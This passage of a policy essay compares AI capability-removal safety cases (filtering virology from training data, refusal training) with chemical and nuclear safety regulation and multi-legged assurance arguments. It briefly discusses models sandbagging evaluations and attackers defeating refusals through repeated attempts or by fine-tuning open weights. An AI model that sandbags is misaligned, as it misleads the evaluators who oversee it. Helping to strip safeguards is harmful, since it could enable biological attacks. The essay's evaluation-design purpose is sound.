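A smaller chemical inventory is more dependable because it limits the damage even if everything else fails. Chemical Processing's *Henry David Thoreau of Process Safety* gives the example of a 100-litre tank, which cannot spill 1,000 litres. Developers who make an inability argument for an AI model likewise assume that every safeguard has failed.

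### Where AI safeguards fit in the hierarchy

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. The best option is to eliminate the hazard. The next best is to substitute something less dangerous, followed by engineering controls such as guards and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and work rules, and finally protective equipment such as gloves. Lower-ranked measures tend to depend more on people doing the right thing every time.

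ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, sets a similar three-step order. The designer makes the machine as inherently safe as possible, then adds guards and other protective devices, and then warns users about any remaining risk. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) discusses this order for machines that contain AI. Its examples of inherently safe design include avoiding sharp edges and fitting a less powerful engine, so that a moving part cannot hit anyone hard. If electronics or software provide the protection, the designer also has to deal with malfunctions, under a standard such as IEC 61508. A model that never learned virology is like a machine with a weak engine, while a model with refusal training is more like one with a powerful engine and a software speed limit, because the power is still there if the limit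 fails.

| Level | At a chemical plant | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | A process that never makes MIC | Training data with no hazardous virology |
| Substitution | A less toxic chemical | A narrow model in place of a general one |
| Engineering controls | Blast walls, gas scrubbers | Refusal training, classifiers that block dangerous requests |
| Administrative controls | Limits on how full staff may fill a tank | Identity checks, staff who review suspicious accounts |
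| Protective equipment | Respirators | Respirators and vaccines for the people an attacker might target |

Little published work applies these ideas to AI, and most of it concerns general principles. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends learning from safety engineering and describes a "pipeline-aware" approach that examines design choices from the first idea for a model to its deployment. Nobody seems to have published an account of how Kletz's four strategies would apply to what a model knows. The placements in both tables are therefore judgments, and several are open to dispute.

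Data filtering is the most important of these. A perfect filter would eliminate the material, but a filter that misses 1% only minimises it. The two existing classifications of AI safeguards also classify filtering differently. The Frontier Model Forum groups it with unlearning, as a way to limit a model's capabilities. MIT's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* puts procedures for filtering harmful content under data governance, next to access management, which makes them look more like administrative controls. Both classifications are reasonable, because a company's filtering policy is a procedure that staff might follow badly, while its result is a property of the model.

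Unlearning probably ranks below filtering because, like a locked valve on a full tank, it contains the hazard without removing it. Removable modules are harder to place because their rank depends on who has which copy. For someone who downloads only the reduced version, the developer has eliminated whatever was in the module. But the developer still has the module, much as a company might keep a full tank at another site.

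Refusal training is an engineering control, and it is better classed as active than passive. The US Environmental Protection Agency draws this distinction in a proposed rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). A passive measure, such as a blast wall, works without human action or energy, while an active measure, such as an alarm, has to detect a problem and respond to it. Although refusal training is part of the weights and needs no operator, the model still has to recognise each dangerous request, as an alarm has to detect a leak, and a clever prompt can prevent that.

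Usage monitoring can be an engineering control or an administrative one. A classifier that automatically blocks an answer is an active engineering control, while having staff read flagged conversations and close accounts is an administrative control. Access limits are mostly administrative even when software enforces them, because someone has to decide whom to trust with the virology version. Keeping the weights private, like putting a fence around an industrial plant, can work very well but doesn't reduce the hazard inside.

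### What regulators give in return

Under major-hazard rules, a company can greatly reduce its regulatory obligations by holding less of a hazardous substance. The US Risk Management Program covers a plant only if one of its processes contains more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. The threshold is 1,000 pounds for hydrogen fluoride and 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes, for MIC. A company that gets below the threshold for every listed substance leaves the programme, but it still has a general legal duty to operate safely, which applies at any quantity.

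Companies above the threshold can also earn lighter treatment. The lowest of the programme's three levels has minimal requirements. A process qualifies for it if there has been no accident with effects outside the site in the last five years and the worst possible release would not reach any homes, schools or other public places. To work out the worst case, the company assumes that the largest vessel loses its contents, so it gets full credit for using a smaller one. It gets some credit for a passive barrier that would survive the accident, such as a dike around the tank, but none for active safeguards such as alarms and automatic shut-off valves.

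The European Union's Seveso III Directive sorts hazardous sites into two tiers, and Great Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations use almost the same system. Lower-tier sites must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier sites must also write a detailed safety report and prepare emergency plans. A site enters the upper tier at 150 kilograms of MIC. The Bhopal tank held about 270 times that amount, while a process like DuPont's would be far below the threshold.

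A company cannot escape the upper tier by holding a little less than the threshold of several toxic substances. It has to divide the quantity of each by its threshold and add up the results. For example, the upper-tier threshold for phosgene is 750 kilograms, so a site with 90 kilograms of MIC and 300 kilograms of phosgene gets:

90/150 + 300/750 = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1

A total of 1 or more puts the site in the upper tier.

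The Seveso rules also count a dangerous substance that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control, even if the company never stores it. This is similar to judging Model B by what an attacker could restore.

Under all of these rules, a company that cut its inventory to save money gets the same relief as one that cut it for safety. Once a company is just below the threshold, it has little reason to reduce its inventory further. But an inspector can check the quantity and reimpose the duties if it rises above the threshold again.

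### The US requirement to look for safer alternatives

Regulators can also require companies to consider safer designs. US policy on this has changed repeatedly, as EPA describes in its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). The agency added accident-prevention requirements in 2017, but most never took effect. It withdrew or changed some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024.

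EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024) made the analysis of safer alternatives compulsory for oil refineries and chemical plants with processes at the programme's strictest level. It places further duties on 662 of these sites, which include plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride for alkylation, and plants that have had a recent accident. These sites must also assess whether an inherently safer design is practicable, and adopt at least one passive measure or something that reduces risk at least as much. They have until May 10, 2027 to comply.

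In February 2026, EPA proposed dropping all of this for existing processes. It would keep the initial analysis for new processes at the strictest level, whatever the industry. Designers of those processes would have to consider inherently safer options before passive, active and procedural ones, but would not have to adopt any of them. The law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule in late 2026 and advised companies to follow the existing requirements until then (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). On September 24, Earthjustice, an environmental group that opposes the change, still described it as a proposal in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

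EPA objects to the 2024 requirements mainly because of their cost, which it estimates at about $209 million a year for the 662 sites. Accidents at these sites caused about $278 million a year in damage on average between 2014 and 2023, so the requirements would have to prevent about 75% of the damage to pay for themselves. EPA knows of no data suggesting they would prevent even half. It also notes that 72% of the sites had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023.

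This argument is fair for ordinary accidents but weak for disasters. Ten years without a disaster like Bhopal is little evidence about the chance of one, and a single disaster on that scale would overwhelm the average. The evidence on whether such requirements work is also poor. In 2019 the agency found that accident rates were no lower in places with similar rules. By 2022 it had decided that New Jersey had too few relevant accidents, at most two a year, to support any meaningful conclusion. There would be even less evidence for judging data filtering by its record of preventing biological attacks.

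The agency's preference for new processes is easier to defend. Estimates of the cost of modifying or replacing a refinery's hydrogen fluoride unit range from $50 million to $900 million, whereas a designer who hasn't built anything yet has more options and can compare them at little cost. Similarly, filtering is inexpensive for an AI developer if it comes before pretraining, but a developer that decides to filter afterward has to repeat the pretraining. A rule requiring developers to consider filtering would therefore be most useful if it applied before the training run.

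### Practical elimination in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators are much harder to satisfy when a company claims its design rules out an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard for reactor design requires that accidents leading to an early or large release of radioactive material be "practically eliminated". A designer can meet this by showing that such an accident is physically impossible, or by showing with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely. Under the agency's guidance, a low calculated probability is not enough on its own.

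If a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel suddenly burst, the emergency cooling systems could not keep the fuel covered with water. No designer can make a steel vessel physically unable to break, so the safety claim rests on evidence that a break is extremely unlikely. The manufacturer uses tough steel and inspects the welds. The operator repeats the inspections throughout the plant's life and tests samples of the steel that have been inside the reactor. In return, the designer does not have to build a system to cope with a burst vessel, so the evidence that the vessel will hold has to be very strong.

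Unlike GPT-2's inability to process audio, Model B's lack of virology knowledge is not close to physical impossibility. Its developer would have to show with high confidence that the knowledge is absent and will stay absent, even though the filter's miss rate is uncertain and the model might infer what is missing. If AI regulators copied the nuclear approach, a developer that wanted to do without safeguards for virology would need stronger evidence than one that kept them. After release, it would also have to repeat its attempts to restore the capability as better coding agents and cheaper computing made restoration easier.

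### How far the comparison holds

An inspector can measure how much of a chemical a tank holds, but a model's capability can't be measured that way. The amount of hazardous text in the training data is a poor substitute. Halving the methyl isocyanate in a tank roughly halves what can escape, whereas OpenAI saw little effect from halving several of gpt-oss's biology datasets. AI regulators have so far used the amount of computation in training, which is easier to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Filtering the training data would hardly change that number, so it would not bring a model below the threshold the way a smaller tank brings a chemical plant below its regulatory threshold.

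The best reply is that a chemical threshold is also only a rough guide to harm. Ten tonnes of a toxic gas is more dangerous beside a school than in a desert, but regulators still find quantities useful. For a filtered model, the nearest equivalent to a quantity is the cost of restoring the capability, which evaluators can express in dollars and for which regulators could set a minimum. However, an experiment gives only an upper limit on that cost, because a more skilled team might restore the capability for much less. Inspectors don't face this problem when they measure how much of a chemical is in a tank.

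A company that has emptied its chemical tank can order another delivery, just as a model can regain a removed capability through fine-tuning or a search tool. Regulators can tolerate this risk with chemicals because the company has to place the order, they know where the plant is, and the company's duties resume if the chemical returns. If a model's weights are private, the developer similarly decides whether to fine-tune it or connect a search tool, and a regulator could require the developer to report either change.

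The reply fails for open weights, because anyone with a copy can restore the capability without telling the developer or the regulator. It is as if the company had given thousands of empty tanks to strangers who could easily get MIC for free. Controlling the supply of MIC would help much more than making the tanks smaller. For the same reason, restricting access to the missing data looks more promising for open models than filtering alone.

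A related difference is that Kletz's argument was mainly about accidents. A small inventory also helps against sabotage, since a saboteur who breaks into a plant with 10 kilograms of MIC can release only 10 kilograms. But an attacker who has Model B can give it as much virology material as they can find, so filtering limits only what they can get from the model without adding anything to it.

Designing out one hazard can create or increase another. The EPA calls this risk-shifting and cites it as a reason not to force existing plants to change. A plant that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto the roads. Refrigerator manufacturers once replaced toxic and flammable coolants with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were far safer in a kitchen. Scientists later discovered that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

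Filtering could shift risk too. A vaccine researcher might get worse answers from Model B and switch to an unfiltered model with weaker safeguards. The developer might connect a search tool to replace the missing biology knowledge, or spend less on monitoring because it believed the filter had solved the problem. These risks are a reason to compare whole products instead of counting only the knowledge that the filter removed. EPA proposes to collect information on which safer designs companies considered for new processes, which they rejected, and why. An AI developer could keep a similar record of what it chose to filter, what it expected to lose, and whether users or staff then did something that brought the risk back.

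Dobbe (2022) objects more broadly, in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on the people who use it and the institutions around it. The argument draws on decades of research into accidents in software-controlled systems, but it applies to chemical plants as well. Storing 40 tonnes of MIC at Bhopal was a design choice, but so many people died partly because the plant was next to a crowded city and its managers had let the safeguards lapse. A smaller tank would still have saved many lives. Dobbe's objection is a good reason not to rest a whole safety case on data filtering, but it doesn't show that filtering deserves no credit.

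## Whether design evidence can reduce the amount of testing

If a filter deserves some credit, Model B's developer will probably want to do less testing in return. It has already paid for the filtering, the records and the small paired models, and may ask why Model B should undergo every test that Model A does.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked for decades on a version of the question of whether design evidence can reduce testing. They often support a claim with two arguments, called "legs", one about how the developer built the software and one about how the finished product behaves.

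### Why more of the same testing stops helping

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider software that protects a plant in an emergency. Each time the software has to act is called a demand, and engineers want to claim that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. They run 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. Software that failed on exactly 1 in 1,000 would have a 1% chance of such a run (0.999^4603 ≈ 0.01), so the engineers can be 99% confident in their claim.

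That figure assumes that the simulated demands are representative of real ones and independent of each other. If the engineers are not certain of this, their remaining doubt has the following limit:

doubt after a passed test ≤ α × P(assumptions true) + P(assumptions false)

Here α is the doubt that would remain if the assumptions were certainly true. In the example, it is 1%. If the engineers are 99% sure of their assumptions, the limit is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 2%, so a 1% doubt about the assumptions roughly doubles the remaining doubt. Another 4,603 demands without a failure would cut α to 0.01%, but the limit would still be just over 1%.

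Evaluators of AI models are usually much less sure of their assumptions. Suppose they are 80% sure that their questions resemble what a real attacker would ask. Even if α is only 1%, the limit is 20.8%, and unlimited testing of the same kind would reduce it only to 20%. The formula is pessimistic because it treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, whereas a model may lack a capability even if the evaluators chose their questions badly. But if they did choose badly, asking more questions of the same kind would not show whether the model lacks the capability.

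Doubts also add up across an argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a small fragment of an inability case about cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They expected this to be very hard, and suggested that several diverse arguments for one claim might do better.

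### What a second leg adds

A second leg is most useful if it can still hold when the first leg's assumptions are false. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, one leg is testing and the other is a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification. Each leg has a 10% chance of resting on false assumptions, and the testing would leave 10% doubt even if its assumptions were true. Testing alone leaves 19% doubt and the proof alone leaves 10%. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, both legs together leave 1.9%.

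This example is too favourable to a design record. A valid proof from true assumptions makes the claim certain, but a model might infer what a filter removed even if the filtering record is accurate. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's less encouraging example with two testing legs, each leg alone leaves 19% doubt, and together they leave 14.5% if there is a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If the assumptions always fail together, the second leg adds nothing.

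Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model of testing combined with proof, in which a reason to doubt one can also be a reason to doubt the other. In a plausible example, testing alone and proof alone each left about 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%.

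They also found that favorable evidence can lower confidence. In another example, successful testing gave 99.96% confidence in the software, and adding a successful proof reduced this to 96.7%. Without the testing, the same proof would have raised confidence from 80% to 96.6%.

A successful proof can be a reason for doubt, because it can suggest that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright assumed that the proof would always succeed if the specification was wrong. In this example, they also assumed that software is rarely flawless, so with a correct specification the proof would succeed less than 1% of the time. A successful proof was therefore over 100 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one. It raised the chance of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%, and software built to a wrong specification was more likely to be unreliable. The numbers are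 extreme, and Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs.

Something similar could happen with a filtering record. Suppose an auditor searches Model B's training data for hazardous documents and finds none. If even good filters usually let a few through, this result may mean that the auditor's definition of "hazardous" is too narrow. If the virology test's questions were based on the same definition, that would be a reason to doubt the test too.

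Someone therefore has to justify the claim that the legs are independent. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) combines 95% confidence from testing with 90% from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. If the methods are independent, the 5% and 10% doubts multiply to 0.5%, which gives 99.5% confidence. If assessors are only 90% sure that the methods are independent and diverse enough, the result falls to 89.5%, which is less than testing alone gave. This seems too harsh, because the tests would still provide some evidence if the methods overlapped. If assessors fell back on the 95% from testing in that case, the overall confidence would be about 99%.

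### Sizewell B and current nuclear practice

British engineers used a two-legged argument for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down its reactor. Hansard (1989), the official record of the UK Parliament, describes a computer-based primary system for all faults and a secondary system without computers for the more likely ones. According to Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, the primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no mistakes. Its target was to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands.

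The argument covered both the quality of the development process and direct examination of the finished system, and good production did not remove the need for testing or static analysis of the software. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the regulator wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype through to production. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a programme to test a representative set of the equipment. Analysts also carried out a static analysis of the code, which is the subject of Ward (1993), *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*.

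The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still expects two kinds of evidence, which its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls production excellence and independent confidence-building. Production excellence includes its own testing programme. For independent confidence-building, people independent of the supplier examine the final product, preferably using different methods.

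ONR accepts that strengthening one leg might reduce what the other has to provide, although "both legs need to be sound". If the manufacturer has already run statistical tests, assessors should check those tests but need not repeat them.

Conversely, if the production process has weaknesses, the company that operates the plant has to compensate with extra measures aimed at them. If the independent checks find many faults, the company must correct them and also re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere. By the same reasoning, if Model B unexpectedly gave good answers to some virology questions, its developer should find out what else the filter missed before training the model to refuse those questions.

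The amount of testing also depends on how confident the regulator wants to be. To support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ONR expects about 46,000 failure-free tests for 99% confidence, but only about 7,000 for 50%. It considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest failure rate anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system.

*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes the practice at EDF Energy, which operates nuclear power stations in Britain. Its engineers use specialist testing especially when a device has to be very reliable or has significant gaps in its compliance with standards. They could not fully assess how one manufacturer had developed a valve controller, so they chose statistical testing, which revealed a configuration problem.

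Testing can also find problems that the documents don't reveal. EDF had no concerns about the existing qualification of a device that detects sudden changes in strain, but in more than 3,000 tests the device sometimes failed to raise the alarm. It was rounding a time setting down to the nearest five seconds, which its documentation didn't mention. The engineers changed the configuration and ran a new set of tests without a failure.

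### Models A and B

Some invented numbers show how much testing a good design record might save. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 30% chance that Model A has the dangerous capability and a 5% chance that Model B does. The test misses a capability that is present 20% of the time, and it never reports one that is absent. Both models pass. The remaining doubt about each is:

doubt = (prior × miss rate) / (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

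For Model A, this is 0.06 / 0.76, or 7.9%. For Model B, it is 0.01 / 0.96, or 1.0%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the capability before testing | 30% | 5% |
| Doubt after passing the test | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Highest miss rate that gets doubt down to 1% | 2.4% | 19% |

Reaching 1% doubt about Model A requires a test that misses about an eighth as often as the one required for Model B. Evaluators could instead give Model A several different tests. If each test independently missed 20% of the time, two would leave 1.7% doubt and three would leave 0.3%. Real tests tend to miss the same things, so evaluators might need many more than three.

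Model B would still need the test, because its 5% starting doubt is five times the target. The reduction in testing also depends heavily on that 5%. If the starting doubt were really 15%, passing the same test would leave 3.4% doubt, and Model B would need a test that missed no more than 5.7% of the time to meet the target.

### A mistake that both legs share

If there is also a 3% chance that the developer's hazard definition overlooks a route to harm that the model can follow, a passed test does not change that chance. Because nobody listed the route, the filter leaves material about it in the training data and the test has no questions about it. This is a common-cause failure, where one mistake undermines both legs of the argument.

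The total doubt is now 3% plus 97% of the doubt about the routes that the developer did list.

| | Doubt about the listed routes | Total doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A after the original test | 7.9% | 10.7% |
| Model B after the original test | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Model B with a prior of 0.5% from better filtering | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Model B with a test that misses only 2% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Model B with both improvements | 0.01% | 3.0% |

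Better filtering and better testing of the same kind both help until the total approaches 3%, after which neither helps much. O'Brien and colleagues' filter and benchmark shared this weakness.

Evaluators can lower the 3% by looking for hazards in a different way. For example, a separate team of virologists could list routes to harm without seeing the developer's definition, then test the model on them. If such a review would catch two-thirds of overlooked routes and it finds none, the 3% falls to about 1%, and the total doubt about Model B falls from 4.0% to about 2.0%. A perfect version of the original test would only have reduced the total to 3%.

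### Putting refusals in front of a missing capability

Design evidence can also support a safety case when it is combined with another safeguard. Littlewood and Rushby analyse a plant with two protective channels, either of which can make the plant safe. Engineers generally cannot multiply the channels' failure rates to find how often both fail, because demands that are difficult for one channel are often difficult for the other. If each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, both may fail on many more than 1 in a million.

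Littlewood and Rushby showed that multiplication does work if one channel is "possibly perfect", which means it is simple enough that it may have no faults that could ever cause a dangerous failure. For a complex channel and a possibly perfect one:

system failure rate ≤ complex channel's failure rate × probability that the other channel is imperfect

The system never fails if the simple channel is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex channel does. Whether the simple channel is perfect does not depend on how difficult a particular demand is, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. If the complex channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands.

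This result assumes the two numbers are known. In practice, assessors who see the complex channel fail may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate probability for common causes. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the same as the product of the two numbers, the total doubles to 2 in 100,000. Improving the channels until the product fell to 1 in 100 million would still leave a total of about 1 in 100,000.

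Their example of a common cause is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers and automatically used the one that its health check rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the warning system blocked its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The faulty health check had therefore disabled the backup too.

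In an AI product, the refusal layer could be the complex channel, and the removed capability could be the possibly perfect one. Each harmful request is a demand, and the system fails only if the refusal layer fails and the model has the capability to help. Suppose the refusal layer fails on 1% of harmful requests and there is a 5% chance that Model B still has the capability. The failure rate is then at most 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 harmful requests. Model B would count as perfect as long as it could not give help above the danger threshold, even if it retained some knowledge of virology.

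The comparison does not hold when attackers can keep trying. After 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the refusals is over 99%, so the chance that the attacker eventually gets dangerous help is close to 5%. The missing capability gives more protection here than the refusals, because repeated requests do not give the model the capability. The 1 in 2,000 figure would badly mislead a reviewer who took it as the risk from a persistent attacker.

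Littlewood and Rushby also define a perfect channel as one that will never fail, however long it operates. Model B might meet that standard until someone connects it to a search tool. An attacker with the weights could both fine-tune the model on hazardous papers and remove its refusals, so access to the weights is a common cause of failure for the two safeguards.

The evidence for perfection would be weaker too. Engineers can keep a backup channel simple and try to prove mathematically that it is correct, and Littlewood and Rushby consider a 0.01% to 1% chance of imperfection credible for such a channel. Nobody can yet do the same for the knowledge in a large language model. Because this kind of argument relies on refusals, it could help justify a product that people use through a website, but not a claim of inability.

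### The argument for less testing

Suppose a reviewer accepts 1% doubt about Model A after a very thorough test, and Model B reaches roughly the same level after a less thorough one. A reviewer who insists on the very thorough test for both has to argue either that Model B's design record provides no evidence or that Model B should meet a higher standard. Holding Model B to a higher standard would be odd, because it would penalise the developer for filtering.

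Model B's developer can also point out that much of the work on Model A goes into ruling out sandbagging and other hidden ability. A model that never learned the material has no hidden ability of this kind to find, so evaluators could spend some of that time on other risks.

The developer could also reasonably ask to retest Model B less often, provided that it does not change the model or its tools. New prompting techniques are a reason to test Model A again, but they matter much less for Model B, which should have little virology knowledge for them to elicit.

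Tests can be expensive enough that reducing them matters. Kuball reports that testing a set of motor protection relays cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of pandemic restrictions. Nuclear inspectors already let strength in one leg of a safety case make up for some weakness in another, and regulators of hazardous chemicals impose lighter duties on companies that hold less of a substance.

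### The argument against

The main difficulty is justifying the 5%. A developer could estimate it from its record with earlier models. If it began by treating every success rate for its filter as equally likely, it would need 18 filtered models in a row that truly lacked the capability before it could put the next one's chance of failure at 5%. No developer has published a record like that for frontier models. The developer would also have had to test all 18 models for the capability, and those tests could have missed it.

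The earlier models may also be poor guides to the new one. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) discuss a tool that checks test results but that engineers have validated only on the previous version of a system. They conclude that the earlier validation is worth nothing if the requirements have changed a little and nobody knows how the changes affect the tool. That conclusion would be too harsh for a series of small paired models with a steady trend across sizes. But OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss with little visible effect, which shows that a developer can take a sensible design step and still have no good reason to lower its prior.

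The developer could reply that it can reuse the small pairs for several models, so testing them once may save work later. This is a good reply if the later models use similar data and training methods. It is weaker if the developer changes the filter, adds synthetic data or gives the next model much stronger reasoning.

An evaluator could also count the filter's benefit twice, by lowering the prior because of the filter and then assuming a lower miss rate on the grounds that Model B can't sandbag. The design record makes it less likely that Model B has anything to hide, but the 5% prior already reflects that. If the filter failed and Model B does know dangerous virology, it could sandbag just as Model A could.

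A smaller test would also be worse at catching mistakes in the design record. The record could be wrong at any of the five links between the hazard definition and the tools people use. If it is, the 5% prior doesn't apply, because that figure is for a model the developer built as planned. If EDF's engineers had cut their testing because the documents looked good, they might have missed the rounding fault.

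Finally, Model B's claim requires attempts to restore the missing virology, and tests with search tools and relevant papers. This could easily take more work than the prompting tests it replaces. However, some of this work is not extra, because Model A's developer would also have to test fine-tuning and tools to claim that its model was safe against an attacker with the weights. If it has not done so, Model A has had too little testing, and comparing the two models does not show that Model B's testing is excessive.

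### Less testing, different testing or more confidence

The developer and its critics may partly be arguing about different things. A reviewer could keep the 1% target and give Model B an easier test, which would reduce the testing. Or the reviewer could give Model B the same demanding test as Model A, with a 2.4% miss rate, leaving about 0.13% doubt about the listed routes instead of 1%. Or the reviewer could spend the same budget on different tests. The table shows what this last option might mean for Model B, compared with a Model A whose developer also claims inability.

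| Test | Amount for Model B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for prompts that bring out hidden virology | Less | There is probably less to find |
| Retesting when new prompting methods appear | Less often | Prompts cannot elicit what the model never learned and cannot infer |
| Basic virology test on the released weights | The same | It can catch a wrong file or unfiltered later training |
| Tests with search tools and hazardous papers | The same or more | The developer may add tools to make up for missing knowledge |
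| Attempts to restore the capability | More | The claim depends on what restoration costs |
| Independent search for overlooked routes to harm | The same or more | The filter may have the same blind spot as the test |

The right choice depends partly on the harm. If the worst outcome is moderate and reversible, 1% doubt may be acceptable, and the developer could save some money by testing less. If the capability could contribute to a pandemic, 1% is high, and a reviewer would have good reason to use the design record to gain confidence rather than to reduce testing.

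But extra confidence from the same test may be worth less than it appears. In the example with a 3% chance of an overlooked route, giving Model B the more demanding test would lower the total doubt only from 4.0% to 3.1%, while the independent review would lower it to about 2.0%. A developer that saved money on prompting tests would do better to spend it on that review.

The reduction in testing also depends on how the model is released. For a model that people use only through a website, prompting tests are a large part of the work, so the reductions in the table could be substantial. Evaluators would have to spend much more of their time on restoration if the weights were open.

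ONR advises inspectors and companies to discuss the choice of methods early and try to settle it for the whole project. An AI developer and its reviewer could do the same before training starts by agreeing on which tests a good filtering record would replace. They could also agree that the developer must run all of those tests if Model B does better than predicted on the basic virology test.
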